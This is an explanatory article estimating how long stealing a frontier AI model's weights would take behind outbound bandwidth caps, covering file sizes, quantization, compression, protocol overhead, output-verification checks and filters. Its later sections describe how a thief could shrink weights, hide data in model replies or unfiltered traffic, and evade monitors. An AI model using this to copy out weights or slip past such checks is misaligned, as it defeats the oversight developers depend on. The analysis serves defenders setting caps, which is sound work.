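# How long it would take to copy a frontier AI model's weights out over a limited network link

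## Model weights, outbound data limits and the units used to measure them

A frontier AI model, one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the model works through a huge body of text and other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The weights stay fixed once training ends. To answer a question, a comparatively short program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), puts them through a long series of multiplications with the weights, and produces the reply one token at a time.

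Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system. The theft of weights is especially serious because anyone with a full copy can run the model. In a study of weight security, the American research organisation RAND (2024) compared the resources needed to build such a model and to use a stolen one. Building one requires data, algorithmic know-how and a great deal of computing power. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

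A copy of a model running on someone else's hardware lacks most of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs classifiers that check prompts and replies and block a narrow class of dangerous material, but these would not cover the copy. The copy keeps the model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests, but the new holder can retrain it, and Anthropic acknowledges the "likely ease" of removing safeguards this way. The owner also cannot take the copy back. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day had leaked irreversibly.

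### An unusually large secret

A frontier model's weights are far larger than most secrets. A 256-bit encryption key takes up 32 bytes (a byte is eight binary digits, enough for one letter of English text). A file of password records may take up a few megabytes, and the source code of a large program tens or hundreds of megabytes. The weights of a frontier model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*), and in February 2026 Anthropic wrote of "multi-terabyte model weights".

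RAND uses the example of a server that may send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, it would take about 0.3 seconds to send a 32-byte key, 25 hours to send a 10-megabyte archive of source code, and 285 years to send one terabyte of weights.

So a limit that makes stealing weights infeasible may do nothing to protect a developer's other secrets. The same asymmetry appears in research on data hidden in a model's ordinary replies. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a statistical test that a defender can repeat after every reply, and some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 replies. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, while leaking the encryption key would take about 8,500, so leaks that slow might be tolerable for weights but not for a key.

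A model's architecture is also small, and RAND notes that an engineer could carry it out in their head. A separate RAND report makes the same point about algorithmic insights, the know-how behind better training methods, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Limits on outbound data therefore help protect weights, but not architecture or algorithmic insights.

### The cap and the boundary

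An egress (outbound traffic) cap is an enforced limit on how much data may leave a protected system per second or per day. It applies at the boundary around the machines that hold the weights. All data leaving across that boundary counts towards the cap, including replies to customers, logs and administrators' sessions.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. A cap on outbound data therefore limits theft even by methods that nobody foresaw, whereas a malware scanner has to recognise the malware. The cap holds only if all outgoing data is counted and the intruder cannot switch the counter off.

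An administrator can set an upload cap in software, far below the link capacity, which is the highest rate the connection can physically carry. But an intruder who takes over that software can remove the cap, and a 100-gigabit-per-second line carries a terabyte in 80 seconds. This is why RAND, for the fourth of its five security levels, calls for a hardware limit, for instance low-bandwidth cables, that applies to the sum of all connections. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, adds several independent meters on the same optical fibre, so that compromising one is not enough to hide a transfer. Greenblatt also counts side channels, such as information carried in the timing of messages, and assumes guards and searches at the door, since a network cap cannot stop someone from carrying out a drive. *Verifying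 LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) treats egress limiting, or limiting outbound data, as a mixture of restriction and monitoring, with rate limits, quotas and enforced formats on every outbound channel.

RAND allows designers to draw the boundary around a single device or a whole data centre, and in the latter case even the developer's own offices are outside. A wide boundary is more convenient because the machines inside it need to exchange data and can do so freely. In the two-computer cluster that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, training traffic between the machines averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second, and at the lower rate a terabyte moves in a little over eight minutes. (They were studying a different measure, a limit on traffic inside a cluster that would permit the use of a model but hinder the training of a new one.) The drawback of a wide boundary is that any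 machine inside it with an unmetered route to the outside defeats the cap. To address this, Greenblatt proposes nested boundaries with upload limits between them: an inner data centre for the weights, a middle one for approved researchers and an outer one that deals with users.

### From proposal to draft standard

RAND published an interim report on weight security in 2023. In February 2024, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, discussed the size of the weight files, which he thought people had neglected. He suggested that, at the extreme, a developer might limit total uploads so tightly that even an attacker in full control of the servers could not get the weights out, while customers could still use the model. Whether that is possible depends on how much output a model produces over its life compared with its own size. Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that the scheme could, relatively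 cheaply, force attackers to breach the building's physical security, and about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without strong guarantees. These odds are best read as one informed person's guess, since he said that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

RAND's final report followed in May 2024 and noted that terabyte-sized weights make theft "easier to monitor or prevent". Where researchers run their own code on the weights, RAND suggested limiting total output to less than, for example, 1% of the size of the weights per year. At the stricter fourth level, it suggested a looser limit of 5% a year, but applied it to all connections instead of only some. At 5% a year, a full copy would take twenty years, whatever the model's size. RAND said that setting the threshold accurately would need more research.

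Some of the specialists RAND interviewed thought rate limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would ruin it.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" alongside its Claude Opus 4 model. These restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments where weights are stored. They were among more than 100 security controls in a package that the company calls the AI Safety Level 3 standard. Most of the package followed established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic described the egress controls as "a more unique, experimental control". It reported that they had already produced a side benefit, because staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems, and why, before they could limit it. The company also saw them as preparation for a time when weights might have to be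 kept on networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic's announcement shows that a company with a large public service can operate some kind of cap, but not that the cap is tight, since Anthropic gave no figure. Its stated goal was to eventually set rate limits low enough to make it very difficult to get the weights out before detection. Later disclosures add little about how tight the cap is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress controls first among ten notable measures and said that the programme as a whole did not cover nation-states with novel attack techniques or insiders with access to the systems that process weights. The controls were still among the ten in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is, but Anthropic had redacted its caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six.

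The most demanding version so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that draws on security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government. "SL5" is the highest of RAND's five security levels and means protection that could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The group's March 2026 draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under one of those controls, SC-7(10), organisations must prevent exfiltration and test whether they have done so. The draft adds that weights must stay inside "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single facility, and that hardware must limit the outbound flow from each enclave. The organisation sets the limit according to the size of the model and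 the attackers it expects, so that copying out the full weights would be infeasible "within acceptable time scales". The draft gives no figure for the rate or the time.

Anthropic and the task force use the cap differently. Anthropic says it slows a transfer and makes it conspicuous, and security systems then block the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues also ask for monitoring, but they want a limit that would still work if every alarm failed, which requires a much lower rate. Under their draft, any larger transfer out of an enclave must go on encrypted physical media, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The draft's stated assumption is that the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where that is false, the organisation needs some other control.

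### Bits, bytes and days

Mistakes of unit are easy to make here, and some of them are large enough to turn a month into a few days.

The most common unit error is confusing bits with bytes. Network engineers state speeds in bits per second, while file sizes are given in bytes, and a byte is eight bits. The abbreviations differ only in one capital letter, with Mb for megabits and MB for megabytes. A link of 100 megabits per second therefore moves 12.5 megabytes per second, and a 1-gigabyte file takes 80 seconds to transfer. Mistaking megabits for megabytes would give 10 seconds. Even specialists make this error. RAND describes its limit of 400 kilobytes an hour as about 100 bits per second, but 400,000 bytes over 3,600 seconds is 111 bytes per second, or 889 bits per second. A cap set at 100 bits per second would be almost nine times tighter than 400 kilobytes an hour.

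A terabyte (TB) is 10¹² bytes, but some software uses the same label for the tebibyte (TiB), which is 2⁴⁰ bytes, or about 1.1 × 10¹². If such a program shows a set of weights as "2 TB", the files hold about 2.2 trillion bytes, and a transfer estimated at 20 days would take about 22. This 10% difference is small compared with the other uncertainties in any estimate of how long a theft would take. Network equipment uses decimal units, so they are the natural choice for transfer times.

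A cap may also be a rate per second or a volume per day. One terabyte a day is 8 trillion bits spread over 86,400 seconds, or about 93 megabits per second. Both forms allow the same daily total, but a volume cap alone allows faster transfers over short periods. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, an average of about 3 kilobits per second. With no limit on the rate, the whole quota could leave over a 100-megabit-per-second link in 80 seconds. This matters a great deal for a secret small enough to fit within the quota, but hardly at all for a theft that needs many months' quota, since the thief must wait for each new allowance anyway.

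| Cap | Bytes per second | Volume per day | Volume per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB per hour (889 bits per second) | 111 bytes | 9.6 MB | 3.5 GB |
| 1 megabit per second | 125 KB | 10.8 GB | 3.9 TB |
| 10 megabits per second | 1.25 MB | 108 GB | 39 TB |
| 93 megabits per second | 11.6 MB | 1 TB | 365 TB |
| 1 gigabit per second | 125 MB | 10.8 TB | 3,900 TB |

With the units settled, the question fits on one line: **how many bytes must move, divided by the rate at which they can leave, and is the answer longer than the time defenders need to stop it?**

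The transfer size is the number of bytes a thief must send out to obtain a working copy of the model. The transfer rate is the permitted outbound rate multiplied by the usable fraction, which is the share of that traffic a thief could fill with weights. The transfer time is the transfer size divided by the transfer rate. It is compared with the containment time, which is how long defenders need to notice a transfer, confirm it and cut it off.

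Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, outbound traffic is capped at one terabyte a day, and the security team needs three days from the start of a transfer to cut the connection. A thief who could use the entire allowance would finish in one day, two days before the cutoff. A thief who could use only a tenth of it would need ten days, so the team would stop the transfer after 30% of the weights had been copied.

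## How many bytes have to be moved

The transfer size depends on how many weights a model has and how much storage each one takes up:

**transfer size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Weights are usually called parameters when people count them. At 8 bits, each parameter takes one byte, so a model with a trillion parameters fills one terabyte. The same model fills two terabytes at 16 bits and about half a terabyte at 4 bits.

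### Number formats

A weight is a number such as 0.0173, and its format determines how many binary digits, or bits, are used to store it. BF16, the most common 16-bit format in AI, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the rough magnitude and seven for the significant digits. Rounding a weight to BF16 changes it by at most about 0.4%. The usual 8-bit format for weights has only three bits for the significant digits, so rounding can change a weight by up to about 6%.

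Four bits allow only 16 patterns, far too few to cover the range of values in a model. Four-bit formats therefore give each group of weights a shared scale. In the MXFP4 format, each stored value is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, and 32 values share a scale that is a power of two. The computer multiplies the stored value by the scale to recover the weight. If the scale is 1/128, a weight of 0.0173 is stored as 2, which the computer reads back as 0.0156, almost 10% too low.

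The shared scale also takes up space. In an MXFP4 settings file on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models, each group of 32 values has one 8-bit scale. That adds a quarter of a bit to each value, bringing it to 4.25 bits. NVIDIA's competing format, NVFP4, uses groups of 16 and takes about 4.5 bits per value. Counting either format as exactly 4 bits per value would underestimate a model's size by 6 to 11%.

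Developers call the conversion to fewer bits quantization, and they do it because smaller weights need less memory and run faster. The loss in quality can be small. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares two versions of a South Korean model. The 8-bit version needs at least 646 GB of memory, and the 4-bit version 370 GB. Memory fell by less than half partly because only some of the model is in 4 bits. The average score on eleven tests fell from 78.95 to 78.19, with the largest losses, about 2.5 points each, on two mathematics tests.

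### Two models with nearly the same size in bytes

The formula can be checked against Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in July 2026. The company's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists 2.8 trillion parameters and MXFP4 weights. MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per weight, so the weights should fill 1.49 TB. A copy of the published files on Hugging Face fills 1.56 TB, about 5% more.

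The gap exists because some of the model is not in MXFP4. According to *Kimi K3*, a profile by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the model's configuration file exempts several components from quantization, including the attention layers (which relate each token to earlier ones) and the parts that process images. Only the routed experts, the sub-networks that hold nearly all the parameters, are stored at 4 bits.

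The published size of 1.56 TB matches a calculation from the model's dimensions and parameter count. VESSL's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a conversion of Kimi K3 to another 4-bit format, includes an inventory of the original's weights. It lists 247,296 expert matrices of 3,584 × 3,072 values each, so the experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters and fill 1.446 TB at 4.25 bits per parameter. Featherless' *Kimi K3* (2026), a hosting service's page, gives a slightly more precise count of 2.78 trillion parameters for the whole model. That leaves about 57 billion parameters outside the experts, or 2% of the total. At 16 bits each, they fill 0.114 TB, which is 7% of the bytes and brings the total to 1.56 TB.

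The sizes of the individual files fit this explanation too. The experts in one layer should take up 15.7 GB. Most of the weight files, which appear to hold one layer each, are 16.6 or 17 GB, leaving about 1 GB for the layer's unquantized parts. Kimi K3 as a whole averages about 4.5 bits per parameter, which is a better figure than 4 or 4.25 for roughly estimating the size of a similar model.

At 16 bits, Kimi K3 would fill 5.6 TB. On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model, one user asked for a 16-bit version and another replied that there was none. Moonshot applied the 4-bit rounding during the later stages of training, so the model learned to work with it, and the published weights are more than a rough approximation of a better original. An estimate that assumed 16 bits would make copying this model appear to take 3.6 times as long as it would.

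GLM-5.1, released in April 2026 by another Chinese company, Z.ai, stores its parameters at 16 bits each. Z.ai's listing, *GLM-5.1*, shows 754 billion parameters, for which the formula gives 1.51 TB. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.1*, reports a matching size on Hugging Face. Kimi K3 has 3.7 times as many parameters but stores them at fewer bits each, so its files are only 3% larger and would take nearly the same time to copy.

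Z.ai's listing also includes an 8-bit version with the same 754 billion parameters. By the formula, it should take up about 0.75 TB, half as much as the 16-bit version. The transfer size therefore depends on the number format as well as the parameter count.

The parameter count itself can vary slightly. Z.ai's headline figure for the model is 744 billion, while SemiAnalysis gives 753,864,139,008 for the published files. The difference of about 10 billion matches the size of an extra layer that predicts tokens ahead of time to speed up replies. The model can run without this layer, so a working 16-bit copy needs 1.49 TB instead of 1.51 TB. This 1% difference hardly affects the transfer time, but it is a reason not to rely on more than two significant figures in a published parameter count.

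### Which copy counts

A developer may hold the same model in several forms, and the largest can be more than twenty times the size of the smallest. Transfer size refers to a working copy, so defenders should base their estimate on the smallest form that runs acceptably and that an intruder could reach.

The largest form is usually a training checkpoint, a snapshot that lets developers resume training after an interruption. It contains the weights and also the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts them. In a common setup that mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, the checkpoint holds four numbers for each parameter:

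- the 16-bit weight used in calculations (2 bytes)
- a more precise 32-bit copy of it (4 bytes)
- two 32-bit running averages that guide the next adjustment (8 bytes)

At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint that includes the optimizer's two running averages would take up 10.6 TB for a model the size of GLM-5.1 and 39 TB for one the size of Kimi K3. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a version of Muon, an optimizer that normally keeps only one running average, so Kimi K3's checkpoints may be closer to 10 bytes per parameter, or 28 TB.

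None of this extra data is needed to run the model. It would help someone continue the original training exactly where it stopped, but a thief with only the weights could still train the model further with a fresh optimizer. An estimate based on the 39 TB checkpoint would overstate Kimi K3's transfer size 25-fold.

The same reasoning applies when a developer keeps a 16-bit master copy of a model but serves customers from a 4-bit copy. If both are inside the boundary, the smaller one sets the transfer size. For example, NVIDIA made the serving copy *GLM 5.1 NVFP4* by converting the experts to 4 bits and leaving the rest unchanged. Going by the model's dimensions, the experts hold about 725 billion of its 754 billion parameters, so the converted model should take up a little under half a terabyte, less than a third of the original. A developer who switches to a 4-bit serving copy to save money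 therefore also shortens the time a theft would take, and would need to lower the egress cap by the same factor to restore it.

A.X K2's scores suggest that a serving copy may be slightly worse than the master, and some thieves might care about the difference. But customers already use the serving copy, so it would probably still be valuable to someone who stole it.

Developers often make several models from one base, such as a general assistant and a version for programming. If further training has changed all the weights, each model needs a full copy or a file of the differences, whose size depends on how much has changed. Some versions consist of the unchanged base and a small set of additional weights called an adapter, so the base has to be copied only once. If the base is 1.5 TB and each adapter is 1% of that, or 15 GB, ten such models take up 1.65 TB, compared with 15 TB for ten full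 copies.

An adapter can also be the only secret part of a model. If a company adapts an openly published model, anyone can download the base, so only the 15 GB adapter has to be copied. The same is true if an earlier theft has already exposed the base. Under the same bandwidth cap, copying the adapter takes a hundredth as long as copying 1.5 TB.

Published specifications are not enough to tell how similar the weights of two related models are. SemiAnalysis found that the configuration files of GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 were identical apart from a software version number, and the models' parameter counts match exactly. The two models clearly have the same structure, but every weight could still be different. Unless the weights can be inspected, it is safest to assume that an unreleased update to a public model might differ from it only slightly.

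### Shrinking the weights first

A thief may be able to shrink the weights before sending them, in which case the published file size overstates how many bytes have to be moved. The formula can account for this by dividing the file size by the shrinkage factor. A factor of 4, for example, cuts both the bytes and the transfer time at any given rate to a quarter.

| Starting copy | Full size | Divided by 2 | Divided by 4 | Divided by 16 |
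|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, if stored at 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB | 350 GB |
| Kimi K3, as published | 1.56 TB | 780 GB | 390 GB | 98 GB |
| GLM-5.1, 16-bit | 1.51 TB | 750 GB | 380 GB | 94 GB |

A shrinkage factor is meaningful only relative to a starting size. Kimi K3's published format is already 3.6 times smaller than 16-bit weights, so applying a factor of 16 measured on 16-bit weights to the published files counts that factor of 3.6 twice. The result would be 0.28 bits per parameter instead of one.

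A model may not survive compression to the smaller figure, 0.28 bits per parameter, intact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites research that put the storage capacity of language models at roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If a model has filled that capacity, compressing it to 0.28 bits per parameter must destroy most of that knowledge. Defenders cannot rely on this limit, because the capacity is a maximum and a real model may hold much less. Li also argues that skills such as reasoning can be packed into fewer parameters, while obscure facts cannot. A thief who wanted a capable programmer might therefore accept the loss of obscure facts.

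Weights can be compressed further than they are for serving today. Developers choose formats that run quickly, but a thief could accept a copy that needed extensive repair before use. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that weights can be made 10 to 100 times smaller than standard practice suggests if the recipient accepts this extra work.

So a defender should choose a divisor explicitly and show the result with and without it. Under RAND's limit of 5% a year, a divisor of 16 cuts the time for a full copy from twenty years to fifteen months. To restore the twenty years, a defender would have to divide the limit by 16 as well, to about 0.3% a year.

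### What outsiders can infer about closed models

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.1 are useful for checking the arithmetic, but their weights are already public, so nobody needs to steal them. Egress caps protect closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the weights. These developers rarely disclose parameter counts, and outsiders usually do not know the number format either. A developer's own security staff can look up the size of the files, but outsiders, including a regulator or customer who wants to judge whether a cap is tight enough, usually have to estimate it.

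The traditional way to estimate a closed model's size is from its price and speed. To produce a token, the hardware reads weights from memory and computes with them, so a larger model tends to be slower, more expensive or both. Erdil (2024) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

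Erdil then calculated how fast and how cheaply a company could run GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on NVIDIA chips rented at $3 an hour. A model about an eighth of GPT-4's size matched GPT-4o's observed speed and price, allowing for some profit. Taking GPT-4 to have 1.8 trillion parameters, he put GPT-4o at around 200 billion, and said this could easily be off by a factor of 2. By the same reasoning, he guessed around 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and cost $15. These models are now two years old, so the numbers are only of historical interest, but they show how many assumptions the method needs. The profit margin and GPT-4's size are both guesses, since OpenAI had not published the size. Hardware and the number of customers served at once also affect speed and price. In a mixture-of-experts model, speed depends heavily on the number of weights used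 for each token, which may be a small part of the total.

Two newer methods estimate a model's size from what it has memorized instead of from costs. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions, from well-known facts to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Models have to store rare facts in their parameters, so larger models tend to store more of them. Li worked out the relationship between score and size using 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. When Li estimated each model's size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 2 of the true size and 86% within a factor of 3. For a new model, Li's 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it. Li says this is less precise than estimating from price and speed, but the two methods have different sources of error, so agreement between them would make both estimates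 more credible. Li's method will underestimate the size of a model trained to decline questions when unsure.

Alan Thompson, who compiles tables of model sizes, reproduces an estimate from an earlier version of Li's paper for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a leading model in April 2026. The central figure was 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. All of these are above the largest model in Li's calibration set, so the estimate also assumes that the relationship continues to hold at larger sizes. Converting them to bytes adds the uncertainty about the format:

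| Assumed size of GPT-5.5 | At 4.25 bits | At 8 bits | At 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 trillion parameters | 1.7 TB | 3.2 TB | 6.4 TB |
| 9.7 trillion parameters | 5.2 TB | 9.7 TB | 19.4 TB |
| 28.7 trillion parameters | 15.2 TB | 28.7 TB | 57.4 TB |

The largest entry in the table is 34 times the smallest. Other evidence is broadly consistent with this range but doesn't narrow it much. A post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, assumes about 10 trillion parameters for the models of 2026, based on how much memory the available hardware has. This is an informed guess by someone outside the companies. Anthropic, which is a developer, refers to "multi-terabyte model weights", but that would fit almost any entry in the table.

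*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates only a minimum for a model's size. Nikolić gives the model fragments of famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and records how often it predicts the next word correctly. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, so differences in recall should mostly reflect size. Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 open models without separate experts, then tested it on 16 open mixture-of-experts models. The true size was above the estimated minimum for all 16.

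A minimum size is more useful than a central estimate for judging a cap, because a cap tight enough for the smallest plausible copy is also tight enough for a larger one. A cap based on the central estimate is too loose if the model turns out to be small. For GPT-5.5, the cautious starting point would be the 1.7 TB in the table's first row, before dividing by any shrinkage factor. That is only slightly larger than Kimi K3's published files.

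## Transfer time at different sizes and capped rates

Suppose a data centre holds a closed model whose weights take up 1.56 TB, the same as Kimi K3's. Its external link can carry 10 gigabits per second (Gb/s), but an egress cap limits outbound traffic to 100 megabits per second (Mb/s). A thief might need from 21 minutes to 15 days to copy the weights out, depending on which of four rates the calculation uses.

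| Rate | Value in this example | Time for 1.56 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Link capacity | 10 Gb/s | 21 minutes |
| Egress cap | 100 Mb/s | 34.7 hours |
| Payload rate, after protocol overhead | 95 Mb/s | 36.5 hours |
| Part a thief could fill (here a tenth of the payload) | 9.5 Mb/s | 15 days |

Link capacity determines the transfer time only if the intruder can remove the cap. Otherwise, the calculation starts from the capped rate, and the other two rates are reductions from it.

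The payload rate is lower than the cap because part of the traffic is protocol overhead. Ethernet, the usual standard for wired networks, sends data in frames, and a standard frame has room for 1,500 bytes. The internet protocols normally use 40 of those bytes for addresses and other control information. Ethernet adds another 38 bytes per frame, counting the pause between frames. So 1,460 of every 1,538 bytes are payload, or about 95%.

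Overhead takes up a far larger share of short messages. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt imagines a data centre that sends heavily compressed replies in batches, each containing ten tokens for each of 128 queries. At his optimistic 0.1 bits per token, a batch contains 16 bytes of content. An ordinary frame would add 78 bytes of overhead, so only 17% of the traffic would be content. Greenblatt therefore assumes that the developer would write its own protocol with less overhead.

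This overhead doesn't help the defender if a thief can hide data in it. Greenblatt thinks ruling this out is somewhat harder than counting every bit on the wire. Treating every bit as usable is the cautious choice, and it shortens the estimated time by only 5% when frames are full.

The size of the remaining reduction depends on how much of the traffic the thief controls. An intruder who has taken over a tenth of the servers sharing a line might fill a tenth of its payload. The usable fraction combines this share with the overhead, so in the example it is 0.095. The formula is:

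**transfer time in seconds = 8 × transfer size in bytes ÷ (cap in bits per second × usable fraction)**

### Times for common sizes and rates

The table below gives transfer times if the thief uses the entire cap (a usable fraction of 1). The sizes come from the parameter counts and number formats discussed earlier. The 4-bit version of GLM-5.1 is roughly 0.5 TB, Kimi K3 is 5.6 TB if stored at 16 bits, and the central estimate for GPT-5.5 at 16 bits is close to 20 TB.

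| Transfer size | 100 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 1 Gb/s | 100 Mb/s | 10 Mb/s | 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 TB | 40 seconds | 6.7 minutes | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| 1 TB | 80 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| 1.56 TB | 2.1 minutes | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 14 days | 144 days |
| 5.6 TB | 7.5 minutes | 75 minutes | 12 hours | 5.2 days | 52 days | 1.4 years |
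| 20 TB | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 44 hours | 19 days | 185 days | 5.1 years |

At 1 Gb/s or more, even the 20 TB model can be copied out within two days. A 1 to 2 TB model takes weeks only when the cap is lowered to about 10 Mb/s.

The row for 1 TB leads to a shortcut. Sending a terabyte at 1 Mb/s takes 93 days, so for any other size and rate:

**days = 93 × terabytes ÷ megabits per second**

A 3 TB model behind a 40 Mb/s cap would take 93 × 3 ÷ 40, or about 7 days. If the thief can use only part of the cap, the transfer time equals that result divided by the usable fraction, so using a tenth of the cap would take about 70 days.

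### Working back from a required time to a cap

A defender usually starts with the minimum time a theft must take and needs to find the cap that achieves it. Rearranging the same shortcut gives megabits per second = 93 × terabytes ÷ days. To make copying 1.56 TB take 30 days, the cap must be about 4.8 Mb/s, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream. For 90 days it must be 1.6 Mb/s, and for a year 0.4 Mb/s. RAND's suggested limit of 5% of the weights per year comes to about 20 kilobits per second for this model, slower than a 1990s dial-up modem.

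If a thief could first shrink the weights by a factor of 4, the caps would have to be 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1 Mb/s. A defender who is confident that a thief could fill only a tenth of the traffic could instead allow 48, 16 and 4 Mb/s. Those caps would be much easier to work under, which tempts defenders to assume a low usable fraction without good evidence.

Little has been published on how long the transfer needs to take. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares upload limits with a proposal to slow the traffic between groups of chips, to prevent a country from secretly training a large model across many of them. According to the paper, a limit that made each exchange of training data take 10 hours might be enough to discourage such training, but an upload limit that let a thief copy the weights out in 10 hours would clearly be insufficient. Copying 1.56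 TB in 10 hours requires about 350 Mb/s, so by this standard a cap has to be well below that. Thiergart and colleagues list the specific bandwidth thresholds among their draft's open questions. Later sections discuss how long defenders need and how low a cap can go before it disrupts the service.

### How much of the traffic a thief could fill

Greenblatt argues that an attacker could probably use only a small part of the permitted traffic, even after taking over the computers behind the cap. Most of that traffic is supposed to be replies to customers. The attacker would find it hard to keep up a large volume of fake requests for long, and customers might notice a drop in quality if the attacker tampered with real replies. Greenblatt gives no figure for the usable share.

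His argument depends on the attacker wanting to stay unnoticed for a long time. An attacker who did not mind being noticed could cut off every customer and fill the whole line with weights. The usable fraction of the line therefore depends on how conspicuous a theft the attacker is willing to attempt. Behind a 100 Mb/s cap, a defender needs to be able to stop both an open theft of 1.56 TB, which would take 35 hours, and a quiet one using 1% of the traffic, which would take 144 days.

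Checks on the content of outgoing replies can lower the fraction further. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes one such check. A language model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server with the same seed can rerun the model on the same prompt and compare the resulting tokens with the ones that were sent. Small rounding differences between runs sometimes change a token, so the server has to tolerate some mismatch, and a thief could hide data only within that tolerance.

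In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5% of the information in the replies usable for theft, so a thief would need at least 200 times as long. For a 1 TB model and "1000Gb of traffic per day", the paper calculates that the time rises from about one day to more than 200. These figures are correct only if "Gb" means gigabytes. If it means gigabits, the daily traffic is 125 gigabytes, and the times are about 8 days and more than 1,600 days.

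The 0.5% comes from a model about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3, and it applies only to replies that the trusted server checks. Logs, administrators' sessions and other traffic each have their own usable fraction, so the total rate available to a thief is a sum:

**rate available to a thief = (permitted rate × usable fraction) for each kind of traffic, added together**

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposes a simpler check that flags text a language model predicts unusually poorly. He points out that a developer would not have to filter everything. If 1 gigabyte a day could leave unfiltered, a 2 TB model would take 2,000 days to copy out by that route. If up to 100 megabytes of flagged text could still leave each day, sending the model as flagged text would take 20,000 days, so the filter could raise many false alarms without much harm.

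But those 2,000 days cover only the unfiltered gigabyte. Suppose the service also sent out 1 TB of filtered text a day, and a thief could hide data in 0.5% of it. That would add 5 gigabytes a day, and copying the 2 TB would take 333 days. The 0.5% figure is optimistic about the filter, since it comes from the stricter check with the seed, and a capable attacker could write data into text that looks ordinary to a filter like Karvonen's. If the unfiltered traffic were instead 50 gigabytes a day, it would carry ten times as much stolen data as the filtered terabyte, and improving the filter would hardly change the transfer time.

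The usable fraction should be 1 if the limit is to hold however skilled the thief is. A lower value may well be realistic, but the estimate then also depends on the checks working and on how cautious the thief is.

### How errors multiply

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, errors in its inputs multiply. If a regulator's estimates of a closed model's size and its developer's cap could each be off by a factor of 2, and the estimate of the usable fraction by a factor of 3, the calculated transfer time could be off by a factor of 12.

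| Input | Values giving the shortest time | Best guess | Values giving the longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer size | 1.5 TB | 3 TB | 6 TB |
| Cap | 200 Mb/s | 100 Mb/s | 50 Mb/s |
| Usable fraction | 30% | 10% | 3.3% |
| **Transfer time** | **2.3 days** | **28 days** | **333 days** |

The time could be off by a factor of 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 in either direction, so the longest time is 144 times the shortest. Even though each guess was reasonable, the theft could take anywhere from a long weekend to most of a year.

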